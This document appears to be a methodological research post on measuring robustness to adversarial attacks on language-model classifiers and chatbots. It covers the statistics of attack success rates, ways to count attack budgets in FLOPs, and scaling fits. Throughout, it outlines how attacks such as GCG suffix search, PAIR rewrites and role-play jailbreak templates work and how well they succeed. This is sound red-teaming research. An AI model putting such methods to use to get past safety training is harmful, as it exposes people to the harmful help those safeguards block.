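Even for a single fixed model, the measured success rate is only an estimate, because the test set is a sample. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible true rates and, unlike simpler formulas, works well near 0% and 100%. If a share p of n examples flips, the 95% interval is:

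(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

| Measured success rate | 200 examples | 500 examples | 2,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.8% to 5.0% | 1.1% to 3.6% | 1.5% to 2.7% |
| 20% | 15.0% to 26.1% | 16.7% to 23.7% | 18.3% to 21.8% |
| 50% | 43.1% to 56.9% | 45.6% to 54.4% | 47.8% to 52.2% |

With 500 examples, an attack success rate of 50% is uncertain by about four percentage points in either direction. At 2%, the interval is narrower in points but wider relative to the rate, with an upper end more than three times the lower end. The sample excludes examples that the model misclassified before the attack, so 500 Harmless examples leave about 300 for the smallest Pythia model. This widens the interval at 50% to nearly six points in either direction.

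The gap between two models' attack success rates includes sampling error from both. If each model is tested on its own 500 examples and both rates are near 50%, a gap of less than about six points could easily be due to chance. Testing both models on the same examples usually reduces this margin, because an email that is easy to flip for one model tends to be easy for the other.

Differences between trained models seem to cause more of the scatter in this study than sampling error does. In the 2024 version, Howe and colleagues note that cutting the test set from 2,000 examples to 200 barely changed the variance of their results. At a success rate of 50%, that cut raises the standard error from 1.1 to 3.5 percentage points. If sampling had caused most of the scatter, the variance would have risen nearly tenfold. The differences between trained models must therefore be considerably larger than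 3.5 points, and testing more examples would do little to reduce them.

For the classification tasks, Howe and colleagues plot the median success rate over at least three seeds and shade the range from lowest to highest. With three seeds, this range can be mistaken for a 95% confidence interval, but it misses the true median 25% of the time, when all three values fall on the same side of it. Across ten model sizes, two or three such ranges should miss. A fourth seed would fall outside the range half the time.

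Adding seeds narrows a confidence interval, but it can only widen the band between the lowest and highest values. A model size with five seeds may therefore look noisier than one with three simply because it has more seeds.

Bands that don't overlap are weaker evidence of a difference in robustness than they look. If two sizes are equally robust and each has three seeds, all three values for one size will lie above all three for the other in one case out of ten. The ten Pythia sizes form nine neighbouring pairs, so chance alone would separate about one pair this way.

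More finetuning seeds would not solve this, because all seeds for a given size start from the same pretrained model. If that model happens to be fragile, every seed inherits the fragility. The variance of an average over k seeds is roughly:

variance = pretraining variance + (finetuning variance ÷ k)

Suppose results have a standard deviation of 10 points between pretraining runs and 5 points between finetuning seeds. The overall standard deviation is then 11.2 points with one seed, 10.4 when averaging over three seeds, and 10.0 when averaging over a hundred. A researcher can therefore use three seeds to estimate how repeatable the finetuning is, but learns little from them about how another model of the same size would behave.

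### Testing for a trend over ten sizes

All seeds of one size share a pretrained model, so a test of whether size matters should use one value per size, such as the median. Treating the 30 results as independent makes chance patterns look convincing. In the extreme case where the three seeds of each size all give the same rate, a straight line fitted to the 30 points would have a statistically significant slope about 30% of the time when there is no real trend, instead of the intended 5%.

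Kendall's rank test is a simple choice that does not assume any particular shape of curve. Ten sizes form 45 pairs, and the researcher counts the pairs in which the larger model has the lower success rate. Without a trend, this count should be about half the pairs. At the usual 5% level, it must be at least 34 to conclude that larger models are more robust. A curve that falls overall can therefore rise in several places and still pass easily. The post reports two such rises on IMDB, and if each only swaps two neighbouring sizes, 43 of the 45 pairs remain in the expected order.

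A regression of the success rates on the logarithm of the parameter count also estimates how large the effect is. It is better to convert the rates to logits first, ln(p/(1 − p)), because this spreads out values near 0% and 100%. With ten Pythia sizes, the slope's standard error is about 0.31 times the standard deviation of the models' results around the fitted line.

One reading of the checkpoint experiment is that the robustness of models of the same size varies with a standard deviation equal to the effect of a tenfold increase in size. If so, and if robustness improves steadily with size, the larger of two neighbouring Pythia models would look less robust about 40% of the time, because neighbouring sizes differ by a factor of only about 2.3 on average. A regression over all ten sizes would still detect the trend about four times in five, because they span more than a thousandfold range.

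The reversal on Spam between 123.7 million and 6.7 billion parameters is weak evidence that size stops helping on that task. Under the same assumptions, a given pair of models that far apart in size would come out in the wrong order about one time in nine, and this pair was picked out of 45 possible pairs because it stands out.

A perfectly flat line on WordLength would rule out an improvement as large as the one on IMDB, but not a moderate one. If models scatter by 10 points around the line, the 95% interval for the slope extends about 7 points either way for each tenfold increase in size, or about 22 points either way over the whole Pythia range.

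Qwen2.5 has only five model sizes, which give ten pairs, and Kendall's test reaches the 5% level only if all ten are in order. One pair out of order raises the p-value to 8%. The difference between Spam and Harmless in this family could be real, but five sizes are too few to establish it.

The six tasks are not independent tests, because they all start from the same ten pretrained models. One fragile model can cause a bump at the same model size in several curves. A researcher who tests each task separately should also expect occasional false positives, and should decide in advance which tasks and attacks to count.

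Finetuning each of the 50 PolyPythias models once and attacking them would be a better test. It would estimate the slope with about a fifth less error than the original ten sizes, despite covering a much narrower range of sizes. It would also directly measure how much robustness varies between pretraining runs. But the largest PolyPythias model has 410 million parameters, so studying the irregular results on Spam above that size would require new pretraining runs at a billion parameters or more.

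## In what unit should an attack budget be counted?

To compare models of different sizes, a researcher has to give each the same attack. Howe and colleagues ran GCG, the gradient-guided search, for ten iterations against every Pythia spam classifier. But ten iterations against the largest classifier take about 1,500 times as much arithmetic as ten against the smallest, so an attacker with a fixed amount of computing power could run far fewer iterations against the largest. Whether larger models count as harder to attack can therefore depend on whether the researcher fixes the number of iterations or the amount of computation.

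### Five units

| Unit | What it holds equal | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Iterations | the steps of the search | Does the same search fool a larger model less often? |
| Queries | the number of texts the model processes | How many attempts does an attacker need? |
| FLOPs | the arithmetic the attacker's computers do | How much computing does it take to break this model? |
| Pretraining fraction | attack compute relative to pretraining compute | Does the cost of attacking a model keep up with the cost of building it? |
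| Time or money | the attacker's wait or bill | Can a particular attacker afford this today? |

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or multiplication. When the model, attack and text length are fixed, iterations, FLOPs and pretraining fraction differ only by constant factors, so switching between them on a logarithmic axis shifts the model's curve sideways without changing its shape. The choice of unit matters when comparing several models, because each curve shifts by a different amount.

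Suppose one classifier is ten times the size of another, and the same attack fools both on 40% of emails after ten iterations. The two are equally robust if the budget is counted in iterations, but attacking the larger one takes ten times as many FLOPs. Howe and colleagues found something close to this in Qwen2.5, where models of different sizes needed similar numbers of iterations but the larger ones took more FLOPs. They point out that larger models always need more FLOPs to attack, because every attack has to run the model. The extra FLOPs are therefore not evidence that a larger model resists attack any better.

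The number of queries matters most when the attacker has no copy of the model, because the owner of a spam filter, for example, can limit how many emails one sender may test. An attacker who has a copy can test many texts on it, and the owner may see only the finished email.

The word "query" also has more than one meaning. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), which introduces a toolbox for testing attacks on chatbots, counts each forward pass as a query. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) counts each step of the attack as a query, even when GCG tests 128 candidates within that step. A budget of ten queries would therefore allow GCG about 1,300 forward passes under the definition in *Risk Under Pressure*, but only ten under the one in *AdversariaLLM*.

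Attackers spend time and money, but the amounts depend on hardware, software and prices. Ehghaghi and colleagues prefer FLOPs because the count is the same on any processor, and they argue that a hardware-specific factor converts it into hours, energy or dollars. That factor probably differs between small and large models, since small ones often leave much of a processor idle. Their GCG runs took 3 to 10 hours of processor time depending on model size, a roughly threefold range, while their models differed in size by up to 16 times.

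### From tokens to FLOPs

The usual estimates come from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). In a forward pass, each parameter multiplies one number and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations per token. For a model with N parameters:

forward pass = 2N FLOPs per token

backward pass = 4N FLOPs per token

training = 6N FLOPs per token

The backward pass takes twice as much compute as the forward pass because it does two calculations. *TESSERA v2* (2026), a paper on models of Earth observation data, counts 2N for carrying the gradient back through the layers and 2N for working out how each parameter should change. An attacker changes the text and leaves the parameters alone, so in principle GCG needs only the first 2N.

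Each GCG iteration runs one forward and one backward pass to get the gradient, then a forward pass for each of the 128 candidates. For a text of L tokens:

cost of one iteration = 6NL + (128 × 2NL) = 262NL

Skipping the unnecessary half of the backward pass would reduce this by less than 1%, to 260NL. The table uses an example email of 200 tokens, including the prompt and suffix.

| | 7.6 million parameters | 11.6 billion parameters |
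|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 9.1 × 10^9 FLOPs | 1.4 × 10^13 FLOPs |
| 128 candidates | 3.9 × 10^11 | 5.9 × 10^14 |
| One GCG iteration | 4.0 × 10^11 | 6.1 × 10^14 |
| Pretraining | 1.4 × 10^19 | 2.1 × 10^22 |
| One iteration ÷ pretraining | 2.9 × 10^-8 | 2.9 × 10^-8 |

On a processor that sustains 10^14 FLOPs per second and rents for two dollars an hour, ten attack iterations would take 0.04 seconds against the smallest classifier and about a minute against the largest. The attack on the largest would cost 1,500 times as much, but still only about three cents. Pretraining the largest model on the same processor would take over six years and cost about $116,000.

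Counting in FLOPs also makes different attacks comparable. Each RandomToken draw takes one forward pass, or 2NL, so its full allowance of 1,280 draws takes 2,560NL. Ten iterations of GCG take 2,620NL, about 2% more, so the two attacks had nearly equal budgets on Spam, IMDB and PasswordMatch. On WordLength, Helpful and Harmless, GCG ran for only two iterations, which need 524NL, so RandomToken had about five times as much compute. If GCG does no better than RandomToken on one of those three tasks, its smaller budget could be the reason.

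BEAST uses close to the same amount of compute, roughly 2,400NL. The small base model that proposes its tokens adds perhaps a seventh to that when the target is the smallest Pythia classifier, and almost nothing when it is the largest.

### The pretraining fraction

Howe and colleagues divide attack compute by the compute used to pretrain the same model, so that a fixed number of iterations counts as the same effort at every size. All Pythia models trained on about 300 billion tokens, so their pretraining compute is 6 × 300 billion × N, or 1.8 × 10^12 × N. With D for the number of pretraining tokens, the fraction for one GCG iteration is:

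262NL ÷ 6ND = 43.7 × L ÷ D

Both columns of the table end in the same number because N cancels. Within Pythia, the pretraining fraction is the iteration count multiplied by a constant, so plots against either one show the same result, and their agreement is not additional evidence.

The fraction still depends on text length. It is 1.2 × 10^-8 for one iteration on an 80-token prompt and 1.5 × 10^-7 for one on a 1,000-token review, so an attacker limited to a fixed fraction could run about 12 times as many iterations on the prompt. Comparing tasks at equal fractions therefore compares attacks with different numbers of iterations when the tasks' texts differ in length.

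In Qwen2.5, the fraction of pretraining compute that one iteration uses depends on model size, because the number of pretraining tokens, D, differs between sizes. Howe and colleagues estimate D at 18 trillion for the 0.5B model and 10.5 trillion for the larger ones. On a 200-token text, one GCG iteration then uses 4.9 × 10^-10 of pretraining compute for the 0.5B model and 8.3 × 10^-10 for the others. At equal fractions, the attacker therefore gets 1.7 times as many iterations against the 0.5B model, which makes the larger models look more robust even if each iteration is equally effective at every size. Since the token counts are only estimates, any plot of Qwen2.5 against pretraining fraction should be accompanied by a plot against iterations.

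Comparisons between the two families are distorted much more. Qwen2.5 trained on 35 to 60 times as many tokens as Pythia, so the same fraction allows 35 to 60 times as many attack iterations. If a Qwen2.5 model and a Pythia model have the same attack success rate at the same fraction, the Qwen2.5 model has withstood far more iterations.

The pretraining fraction is useful for comparing the compute an attacker needs with the compute developers spend on defence, since both can be expressed as shares of pretraining compute. But the share an attacker needs depends on how developers build larger models. If a developer doubles both the parameters and the training tokens, pretraining takes four times as much compute while an attack iteration takes only twice as much, so a fixed fraction allows twice as many iterations.

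### What the formulas leave out

The formulas count the whole text at every iteration, although a suffix attack can cache the model's work on everything before the suffix and reuse it. If the suffix and the word "Answer:" take up 12 of the 200 tokens, each iteration has to process only those 12, and its compute falls from 52,400N to about 3,100N, or about a seventeenth, plus a single pass over the cached text. The reduction is about the same at every model size, so it doesn't affect comparisons within a model family. It does affect comparisons between attack positions, and between tasks, because long texts then take little more compute than short ones. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) include caching in their FLOP counts in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*.

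The embedding layer is a lookup table, so the model fetches rows from it without doing any multiplication. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* excludes embedding parameters from its parameter count N, but Howe and colleagues include them in their model sizes. These parameters make up most of the smallest classifier, so an attack on it takes about 16% of the compute that the formula gives.

The pretraining estimate for the same model doesn't need this reduction, because during pretraining the model still had its original last layer, which is as large as the lookup table and is used in multiplications. N therefore no longer cancels when the attack's compute is divided by the pretraining compute. With the corrected counts, one GCG iteration against the smallest model takes an even smaller share of its pretraining compute, about 5 × 10^-9, which is a sixth of the share for the largest model.

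Other papers have run into the same problem at small scale. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) includes embeddings in its FLOP counts and notes that their share is small in large models. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) warns that ignoring embeddings can bias estimates for small models. The 6N rule also leaves out the compute used to compare tokens with one another, which is safe only if the number of values in each of the model's vectors is more than a twelfth of the number of tokens in the text. The smallest Pythia model has vectors of 128 values, which is ample for a 200-token email, but Pythia's full 2,048-token context would require at least 171.

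**Early stopping.** RandomToken stops at the first success, so its 1,280 draws are a maximum. If a share q of suffixes flips an email's label, the average number of draws is:

average draws = (1 − (1 − q)^1280) ÷ q

This comes to about 720 if one suffix in 1,000 works and 100 if one in 100 does. An attacker therefore spends less compute on a weaker classifier, while the compute allowed stays the same. A report should give both amounts, especially when it compares an attack that stops early with one that always runs to the end.

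An attacker has to tune the suffix length, the number of candidates and the number of iterations. Trying 20 combinations on 100 emails each takes 2,000 attacks before the first real one. That is a negligible share of the total for a spammer with a million emails to send, but nearly all of it for someone who needs to get a single message past a filter. A FLOP count also leaves out human work, so it understates the effort that went into developing attacks built on hand-written prompts.

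Howe and colleagues report a bug that sometimes undercounted FLOPs when they evaluated a model on several processors at once. It affected only the 11.6-billion-parameter model, and they adjusted that model's figures on Spam to match the other sizes as a fraction of pretraining compute. The adjustment is reasonable, because the same number of iterations should use the same fraction in every Pythia model. But since the adjusted figures assume this relationship, they can't be used to test it.

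A simpler mistake is to confuse the budget for attacking one email with the budget for attacking a whole test set. For a test set of 500 emails, the two differ by a factor of 500. Howe and colleagues divide the total by the number of examples to estimate the budget for a single attack.

### Compute as the main measure: *Risk Under Pressure*

Ehghaghi and colleagues measured robustness mainly in FLOPs. They attacked ten chatbots with 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, and repeated each experiment with ten random seeds. Chatbots generate text, so an attack succeeded when the reply gave harmful help. A separate language model with 8 billion parameters judged each reply.

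The study used GCG with a 20-token suffix and two attacks that need no gradient, JailBroken and PAIR. JailBroken wraps the request in one of eight ready-made templates, such as a role-play scene. In PAIR, a second chatbot rewrites the request after each refusal. Every attack stops at the first harmful reply or at its step limit, which is at most ten steps.

For each step limit, the researchers calculate the share of requests that have succeeded, which they call the risk, and the average FLOPs used per request. They plot these against each other to get a risk-compute curve. Their main summary measure is compute to 50% risk, the average FLOPs per request at the lowest tested step limit where at least half the requests succeed.

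Suppose each step uses 10 TFLOPs (a TFLOP is 10^12 FLOPs), and out of 100 requests, 30 succeed at the first step and 25 more at the second. With a limit of one step, the risk is 30% and the average compute per request is 10 TFLOPs. With a limit of two, the risk is 55% and the average is 17 TFLOPs, because 30 requests stopped after the first step. Compute to 50% risk is therefore 17 TFLOPs per request. Compute per success is higher, at about 31 TFLOPs, because the attacker used 1,700 TFLOPs to get 55 successes.

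The researchers tested the effect of size on three Qwen2.5-Instruct models, which are versions of Qwen2.5 trained to follow instructions.

| | 0.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG: compute to 50% risk (TFLOPs) | 20.0 | 173.7 | 399.7 |
| PAIR: compute to 50% risk (TFLOPs) | 15.5 | 33.9 | 38.9 |
| Templates: compute to 50% risk (TFLOPs) | 8.2 | 13.4 | 22.8 |
| GCG: success within ten steps | 99% | 81% | 73% |
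| PAIR: success within ten steps | 99% | 97% | 97% |
| Templates: success within ten steps | 99% | 98% | 94% |

The budget needed for an attack rises 20-fold from the smallest model to the largest for GCG, but only 2.8-fold for templates. Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that larger size protects strongly against GCG but does little against low-budget attacks. They found nearly the same ratios, 19.8 and 2.7, on a second set of harmful requests that partly overlaps with the first.

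### How much of the 20-fold rise is the price of a larger model?

Larger forward passes account for most of the 20-fold rise in attack compute. The largest of the three models has about 15 times as many parameters as the smallest, so each forward pass takes about 15 times as much compute. If an attack step consisted only of forward and backward passes through the target, the largest model would need only 1.3 times as many steps to explain the rest of the rise. Between 3B and 7B, attack compute and model size both rise 2.3-fold, so there is no sign of extra resistance beyond the increase in size.

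Ehghaghi and colleagues also include the compute used to judge each reply in every step. All three models use the same judge, so judging takes up a larger share of the small model's compute, and the total per step rises less than 15-fold.

The judge's exact share of the compute is hard to work out because the reported totals don't match the stated token counts. The paper gives the judge's input as about 2,000 tokens, which would take 32 TFLOPs per call, but the totals reported for the smallest model are only 8.2 and 20.0 TFLOPs. The 8.2 total has to include at least one judge call, so a call can use at most about 8 TFLOPs, which corresponds to an input of about 500 tokens.

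With the judge at that upper limit and a typical 100-token text, a GCG step takes about 21 TFLOPs on the 0.5B model and 200 on the 7B model, so the reported totals correspond to about one step on the smaller model and two on the larger. On this rough reconstruction, the 20-fold rise combines a tenfold rise in compute per step with a doubling of the number of steps. Without the judge, the factors are 15 and 1.3. Either way, the extra compute needed to run a larger model explains far more of the rise than any added resistance to the attack.

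The same reconstruction changes the comparison with templates. A template step runs the target once, to write a reply, and most of the step's compute goes to the judge. Going from 0.5B to 7B raises the compute per step by only about 40%, so a 2.8-fold rise in total compute again implies about twice as many steps. Much of the difference between the 20-fold and 2.8-fold increases therefore comes from how much each attack uses the target per step.

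The success rates within ten steps are better evidence that size helps more against GCG than against templates. As model size increases, they fall from 99% to 73% for GCG and from 99% to 94% for templates, and they don't depend on how much compute a larger model uses per step. But they come from only three models of one family, and three equally robust models would fall in the expected order by chance one time in six. All three were also trained to behave as assistants, whereas a spam classifier has no comparable training in refusing requests, so the result does not establish how size affects undefended classifiers.

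FLOPs are more informative for comparing different attacks on one model. Reaching 50% risk on the 7B model takes 399.7 TFLOPs with GCG and 22.8 with templates, a 17-fold difference that a count of steps would not show. Beyer and colleagues also found that sampling several replies from a chatbot during an attack could match the usual success rate with up to 100 times fewer FLOPs. This method does not help against a classifier, which always returns the same label for the same text.

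Comparing models of equal size also avoids the problem that larger models take more compute to run. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested four versions of Tulu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model, from successive stages of training. Templates reached 50% risk at 9.2 TFLOPs on the version without instruction training, 52.4 after the first stage of instruction training, 40.9 after the second and 25.7 after the third. Because the model's size and the judge stay the same, these differences mostly reflect the number of steps. The paper records the compute GCG needed on the first-stage version as infinite, but only because GCG did not reach 50% risk within ten steps.

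The paper's other summary figure, average efficiency, needs more care. Its formula divides the area under the risk-compute curve by the total compute, which gives an average risk between 0 and 1. The results are in risk per TFLOP, so the calculation must have included a further division that the formula leaves out. Dividing by compute again would reintroduce the extra compute needed to run a larger model into comparisons across sizes.

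An attacker may also avoid the compute needed to run a large model by searching for the attack on a small one. Ehghaghi and colleagues optimised GCG suffixes on the 0.5B Qwen2.5 model and then used them against Qwen3-8B, a newer model 16 times the size. The suffixes succeeded on 15% of requests within ten steps, and their success rate never came near 50%. However, the compute used for the search did not depend on the size of the target.

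## How does attack success rise with attack compute at different model sizes?

Models are hard to compare at a single attack strength when all the success rates are near 100%. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) ran into this problem when they gave GCG more iterations in *Effects of Scale on Language Model Robustness*, an intermediate version of the study. They therefore attacked every model at many strengths and measured how quickly the success rate rises with attack compute.

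### The logit-log fit

Howe and colleagues plot the logit of the success rate against the logarithm of attack compute and fit a straight line. They use base-10 logarithms on both axes, which gives the same slope as natural logarithms on both. If p is the success rate and κ the compute, the line is:

log10(p/(1 − p)) = a × log10(κ) + b

The number a is the attack slope and b is the intercept. The ratio p/(1 − p) is the odds of success, so a 10% success rate has odds of 1 to 9, or 0.11. Raising 10 to the power of each side gives the odds directly:

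p/(1 − p) = 10^b × κ^a

Ten times the compute therefore multiplies the odds by 10^a. Solving for p gives:

p = (10^b × κ^a) ÷ (1 + 10^b × κ^a)

When success is rare, 10^b × κ^a is far below 1 and the denominator is close to 1, which leaves:

p ≈ 10^b × κ^a

At low success rates, p therefore grows as compute to the power a. When success is nearly certain, the same term is far above 1, and the failure rate becomes:

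1 − p = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^b × κ^a) ≈ 10^(−b) × κ^(−a)

The failure rate then shrinks as compute to the power −a.

Neither approximation works well in the middle of the range, where calculating with odds is safer. Suppose an attack succeeds on 10% of emails and the attacker spends ten times as much compute. With a slope of 1, the odds rise from 0.11 to 1.11, which corresponds to a success rate of 53%. With a slope of 0.7, they rise by a factor of 5.0 to 0.56, or a success rate of 36%. The low-success approximation would have given 100% and 50%.

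| Attack slope | From 1%, with ten times the compute | From 10% | From 90% | Compute needed to go from 10% to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.6% | 15% | 93.4% | 59,000 times |
| 0.7 | 4.8% | 36% | 97.8% | 23 times |
| 1 | 9.2% | 53% | 98.9% | 9 times |
| 2 | 50% | 92% | 99.9% | 3 times |

### What the slope and the intercept measure

Each email has a break point, the smallest amount of compute at which the attack flips its label. If flipped emails stay flipped as the attack continues, the success rate at any compute budget is the share of emails whose break points fall within that budget. The fitted line therefore describes how break points are distributed across the test set.

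The slope reflects how similar the break points are. Going from 10% success to 90% takes 81^(1/a) times as much compute, where a is the slope. That is 9 times as much for a slope of 2 and 81 times as much for a slope of 1. A shallow slope means that some emails take far more compute to flip than others. A classifier with a shallow slope isn't necessarily robust, because half the emails might flip with very little compute and the rest only with much more.

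The intercept b sets the height of the line, and a lower line means a more robust model at that budget. But b is the logit of attack success at κ = 1. If compute is measured as a fraction of pretraining compute, then at κ = 1 an attack on one email uses as much compute as pretraining the model, about a million times more than the GCG attacks that Howe and colleagues ran. That far from the data, a small error in the slope causes a large error in b. It is better to compare heights at a budget within the tested range, such as a ten-millionth of pretraining compute.

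Gleave says the lines for larger models both start lower and rise less steeply. A difference in slope matters more when the attacker wants a higher success rate. Suppose GCG succeeds on 10% of emails after two iterations against each of two classifiers, and the slope is 1.5 for the first and 1 for the second. Reaching 50% takes about 9 iterations against the first and 18 against the second, while reaching 90% takes about 37 and 162.

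Changing the unit of compute affects only the height. If C is a constant for a given model, such as its pretraining compute, then:

a × log10(κ) + b = a × log10(κ/C) + (b + a × log10(C))

The slope is still a, but the intercept has moved by a × log10(C). Suppose the smallest and largest Pythia classifiers had identical curves when plotted against iterations, with a slope of 1. At the FLOP budget where the attack succeeds on 50% of emails against the smallest model, it would succeed on only 0.07% against the largest, because each iteration takes 1,500 times as much arithmetic. Plotted against pretraining fraction, the two curves would coincide. Switching among these units can therefore change conclusions about the curves' heights, but not about their slopes.

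### Slopes by task, attack and family

Attack success rose smoothly with compute at every model size and for every attack. On Spam, GCG reached 50% success against Pythia with about a millionth of the model's pretraining compute, or roughly 34 iterations on a 200-token email. Among the Pythia models, but not the Qwen2.5 models, larger ones needed more iterations to reach the same success rate.

When attack compute is the same fraction of pretraining compute for each model, the attacker gets 1.7 times as many iterations against the 0.5B Qwen2.5 model as against the larger ones. If all sizes were equally robust per iteration and the slope were 1, a budget that breaks 50% of examples on the 0.5B model would break 37% on the larger ones.

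Howe and colleagues tested whether slopes change with model size by fitting one line per model and regressing the slopes on the logarithm of size. The table gives their results for GCG on Pythia, where R² is the share of the variation in slopes that the regression explains.

| Task | Change in attack slope per tenfold increase in size | R² |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB | −0.42 | 0.78 |
| Helpful | −0.33 | 0.80 |
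| Harmless | −0.24 | 0.18 |
| Spam | −0.08 | 0.09 |
| PasswordMatch | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| WordLength | +0.07 | 0.02 |

Howe and colleagues conclude that attackers generally gain less from extra compute against larger models in the first four tasks. The evidence is strong only for IMDB and Helpful. With ten model sizes, R² must exceed about 0.40 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and the values for Harmless and Spam are well below that. The change on Spam is also small, about 0.25 over the whole Pythia range, compared with 1.3 on IMDB.

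Model size had almost no effect on the slope for PasswordMatch and WordLength. The intermediate version of the study also reports that size made little difference to robustness at a fixed budget on WordLength, but it doesn't report this for PasswordMatch. An unchanged slope does not by itself mean that size makes no difference, because a larger model can be harder to attack at a given budget even if extra compute helps the attacker just as much as it does against a smaller model.

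The other attacks and the second model family give a less regular picture:

| Family and attack | Slope falls with size | No clear change | Slope rises with size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, GCG | IMDB, Helpful, Harmless, Spam | PasswordMatch, WordLength | |
| Pythia, RandomToken | IMDB, Helpful, Harmless, Spam, PasswordMatch | | WordLength |
| Pythia, BEAST | Harmless | | Spam |
| Qwen2.5, GCG | Spam | | Harmless (by the fit) |
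| Qwen2.5, BEAST | Harmless | | Spam |

The slope falls in 12 of the 18 combinations, many of which share the same pretrained models. The regression for RandomToken is weak on IMDB (R² = 0.13) but strong on Spam (R² = 0.79).

On Spam, BEAST's slopes rose with model size in both families, so the trend is less likely to be a fluke in one set of models. But BEAST's suffix grows as the search runs, so the cause could be either the longer search or the added text.

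Howe and colleagues warn that the Qwen2.5 fit for GCG on Harmless is deceptive. Larger models appear to hold up better as attack compute grows, yet the regression gives them steeper slopes. They don't explain the mismatch, but saturation could produce a similar one. Suppose GCG runs for 2, 16 and 128 iterations and succeeds on 80%, 97% and 98% of examples against a small model, and on 5%, 20% and 50% against a large one. The fitted slopes are 0.60 for the small model and 0.71 for the large one. The small model's slope is lower only because the attack has almost no examples left to break. Slopes should therefore always appear alongside success rates, and researchers should be wary of fitting points near 0% or 100%.

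The choice of attack affects the slope much more than model size does. On Spam, GCG's slopes are between about 1 and 1.8, while RandomToken's are between about 0.15 and 0.3. If both attacks started at 10% success, ten times the compute would raise GCG's success rate to 74% with a slope of 1.4, but RandomToken's to only 15% with a slope of 0.2.

### Repeated random draws

RandomToken succeeds within T draws with probability 1 − (1 − q)^T, where q is the chance that a single draw flips the email's label. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) applies the same formula to chatbots and notes that it assumes independent attempts and a fixed q for each request.

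If q were the same for every email, the slope of the logit-log curve would rise from 1 at low success rates to 1.4 at 50% and 2.6 at 90%. RandomToken's slopes are far lower, which suggests that q varies greatly between emails. The attack quickly succeeds on the vulnerable emails, then spends most of its remaining compute on resistant ones.

The table compares two invented test sets with the same average q. In one, every email has a q of 2.8%. In the other, a quarter of the emails have a q of 10%, a quarter 1%, a quarter 0.1% and a quarter 0.01%.

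| Draws per email | Success when all emails are alike | Success when emails differ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 25% | 19% |
| 100 | 94% | 43% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 68% |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | 91% |

In the mixed set, the slope between 10 and 1,000 draws is only about 0.5, although the formula for each email has not changed. RandomToken's even lower slopes on Spam imply a wider spread of q, perhaps including emails that no ten-token suffix can flip. Some distributions of q also produce an exact straight line. If q follows an exponential distribution with a small mean m, the odds of success after T draws are m × T, so the logit-log fit has a slope of 1.

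Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, used this reasoning to explain results from language models that get many attempts at a task. They studied Pythia models on 128 mathematics problems and chatbots attacked with 159 harmful requests. On each problem or request, the failure rate fell exponentially with the number of attempts, but the average over most test sets followed a power law. They proved that the power law appears when very small values of q are common enough. If the density of q near zero is proportional to q^(c − 1), the average failure rate after T attempts shrinks as T^(−c).

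This matches the high-success limit of the logit-log fit, with c in place of a. For one chatbot, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, failures fell faster than the power law. The attack broke every request within the sampling budget, so no group of very resistant requests slowed the fall in the average.

GCG does not fit the repeated-draw model because each iteration improves on the suffix from the last. Doubling the number of independent draws can at most double the success rate, so at low success rates their slope cannot be much above 1. A GCG slope near 2 at low success rates would mean that later iterations raise the success rate more than earlier ones. At higher success rates, a steep slope is weaker evidence of this because random draws on similar emails can also produce a steep slope.

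### How far the fit can be trusted

Howe and colleagues ran GCG for up to about 128 iterations, so their fits cover only a roughly 100-fold range of compute, and many questions about attackers fall outside it. In the intermediate version of the study, GCG succeeded on less than 20% of film reviews against the largest Pythia model. If reaching that success rate took ten iterations and the slope is about 1, the fit implies that reaching 99% would take at least 4,000 iterations, about 30 times the longest run.

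Two papers from 2026 give reasons to doubt such extrapolations, at least for repeated attempts on chatbots. In *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026) show that how quickly the attacker's average failure rate falls with more samples depends on the prompts where the model is safest. The failure rate follows a power law if the chance of a safe reply comes arbitrarily close to 100% on some prompts, but eventually falls exponentially if that chance never exceeds some limit below 100%. With a limit of 90%, for example, the failure rate after 100 samples is at most 0.9^100, or about 0.003%. They observed the faster decline when sampling repeatedly from a small Llama model with GCG-optimised prompts.

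Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes both the power law and this explanation for its breakdown. In Biroli's model, q follows a roughly log-normal distribution across prompts, so the exponent grows slowly with the number of attempts and never becomes constant. Biroli attributes the exponential decline to the limited size of the test sets. Any finite set has a hardest prompt, and once only a few prompts remain unbroken, the failure rate falls exponentially at a speed set by those few.

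Under either explanation, a straight line fitted at moderate budgets would underestimate the success of an attacker who makes many more attempts. For classifiers, the line could also overestimate success. If some emails have no ten-token suffix that flips them, or if GCG gets stuck on them, success levels off below 100%.

Biroli extrapolated successfully from 100 to 10,000 attempts, but used a five-parameter model of how prompts differ. The data were 300 replies to each of 100 altered versions of every prompt. The method assumes independent attempts, and Biroli excludes iterative attacks such as GCG. Schaeffer and colleagues likewise found that fitting the distribution of q predicted the exponent better than fitting a line to the average, with about one-tenth the error in tests on synthetic data. A researcher could fit this distribution for RandomToken by continuing to draw suffixes after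 the first success and counting how many flip each email.

For GCG, no comparable method exists, and Howe and colleagues do not report testing their fit on held-out budgets. A forecast for two or three times the longest run seems reasonable, but one for ten times is a rough guess. Even if the line stays straight, an error of 0.1 in the slope, in either direction, turns a 50% forecast at ten times the compute into a range of 44% to 56%, and a 50% forecast at a million times into a range of 20% to 80%. A simple check is to fit the line on runs of up to 32 iterations and see how well it predicts success at 128.

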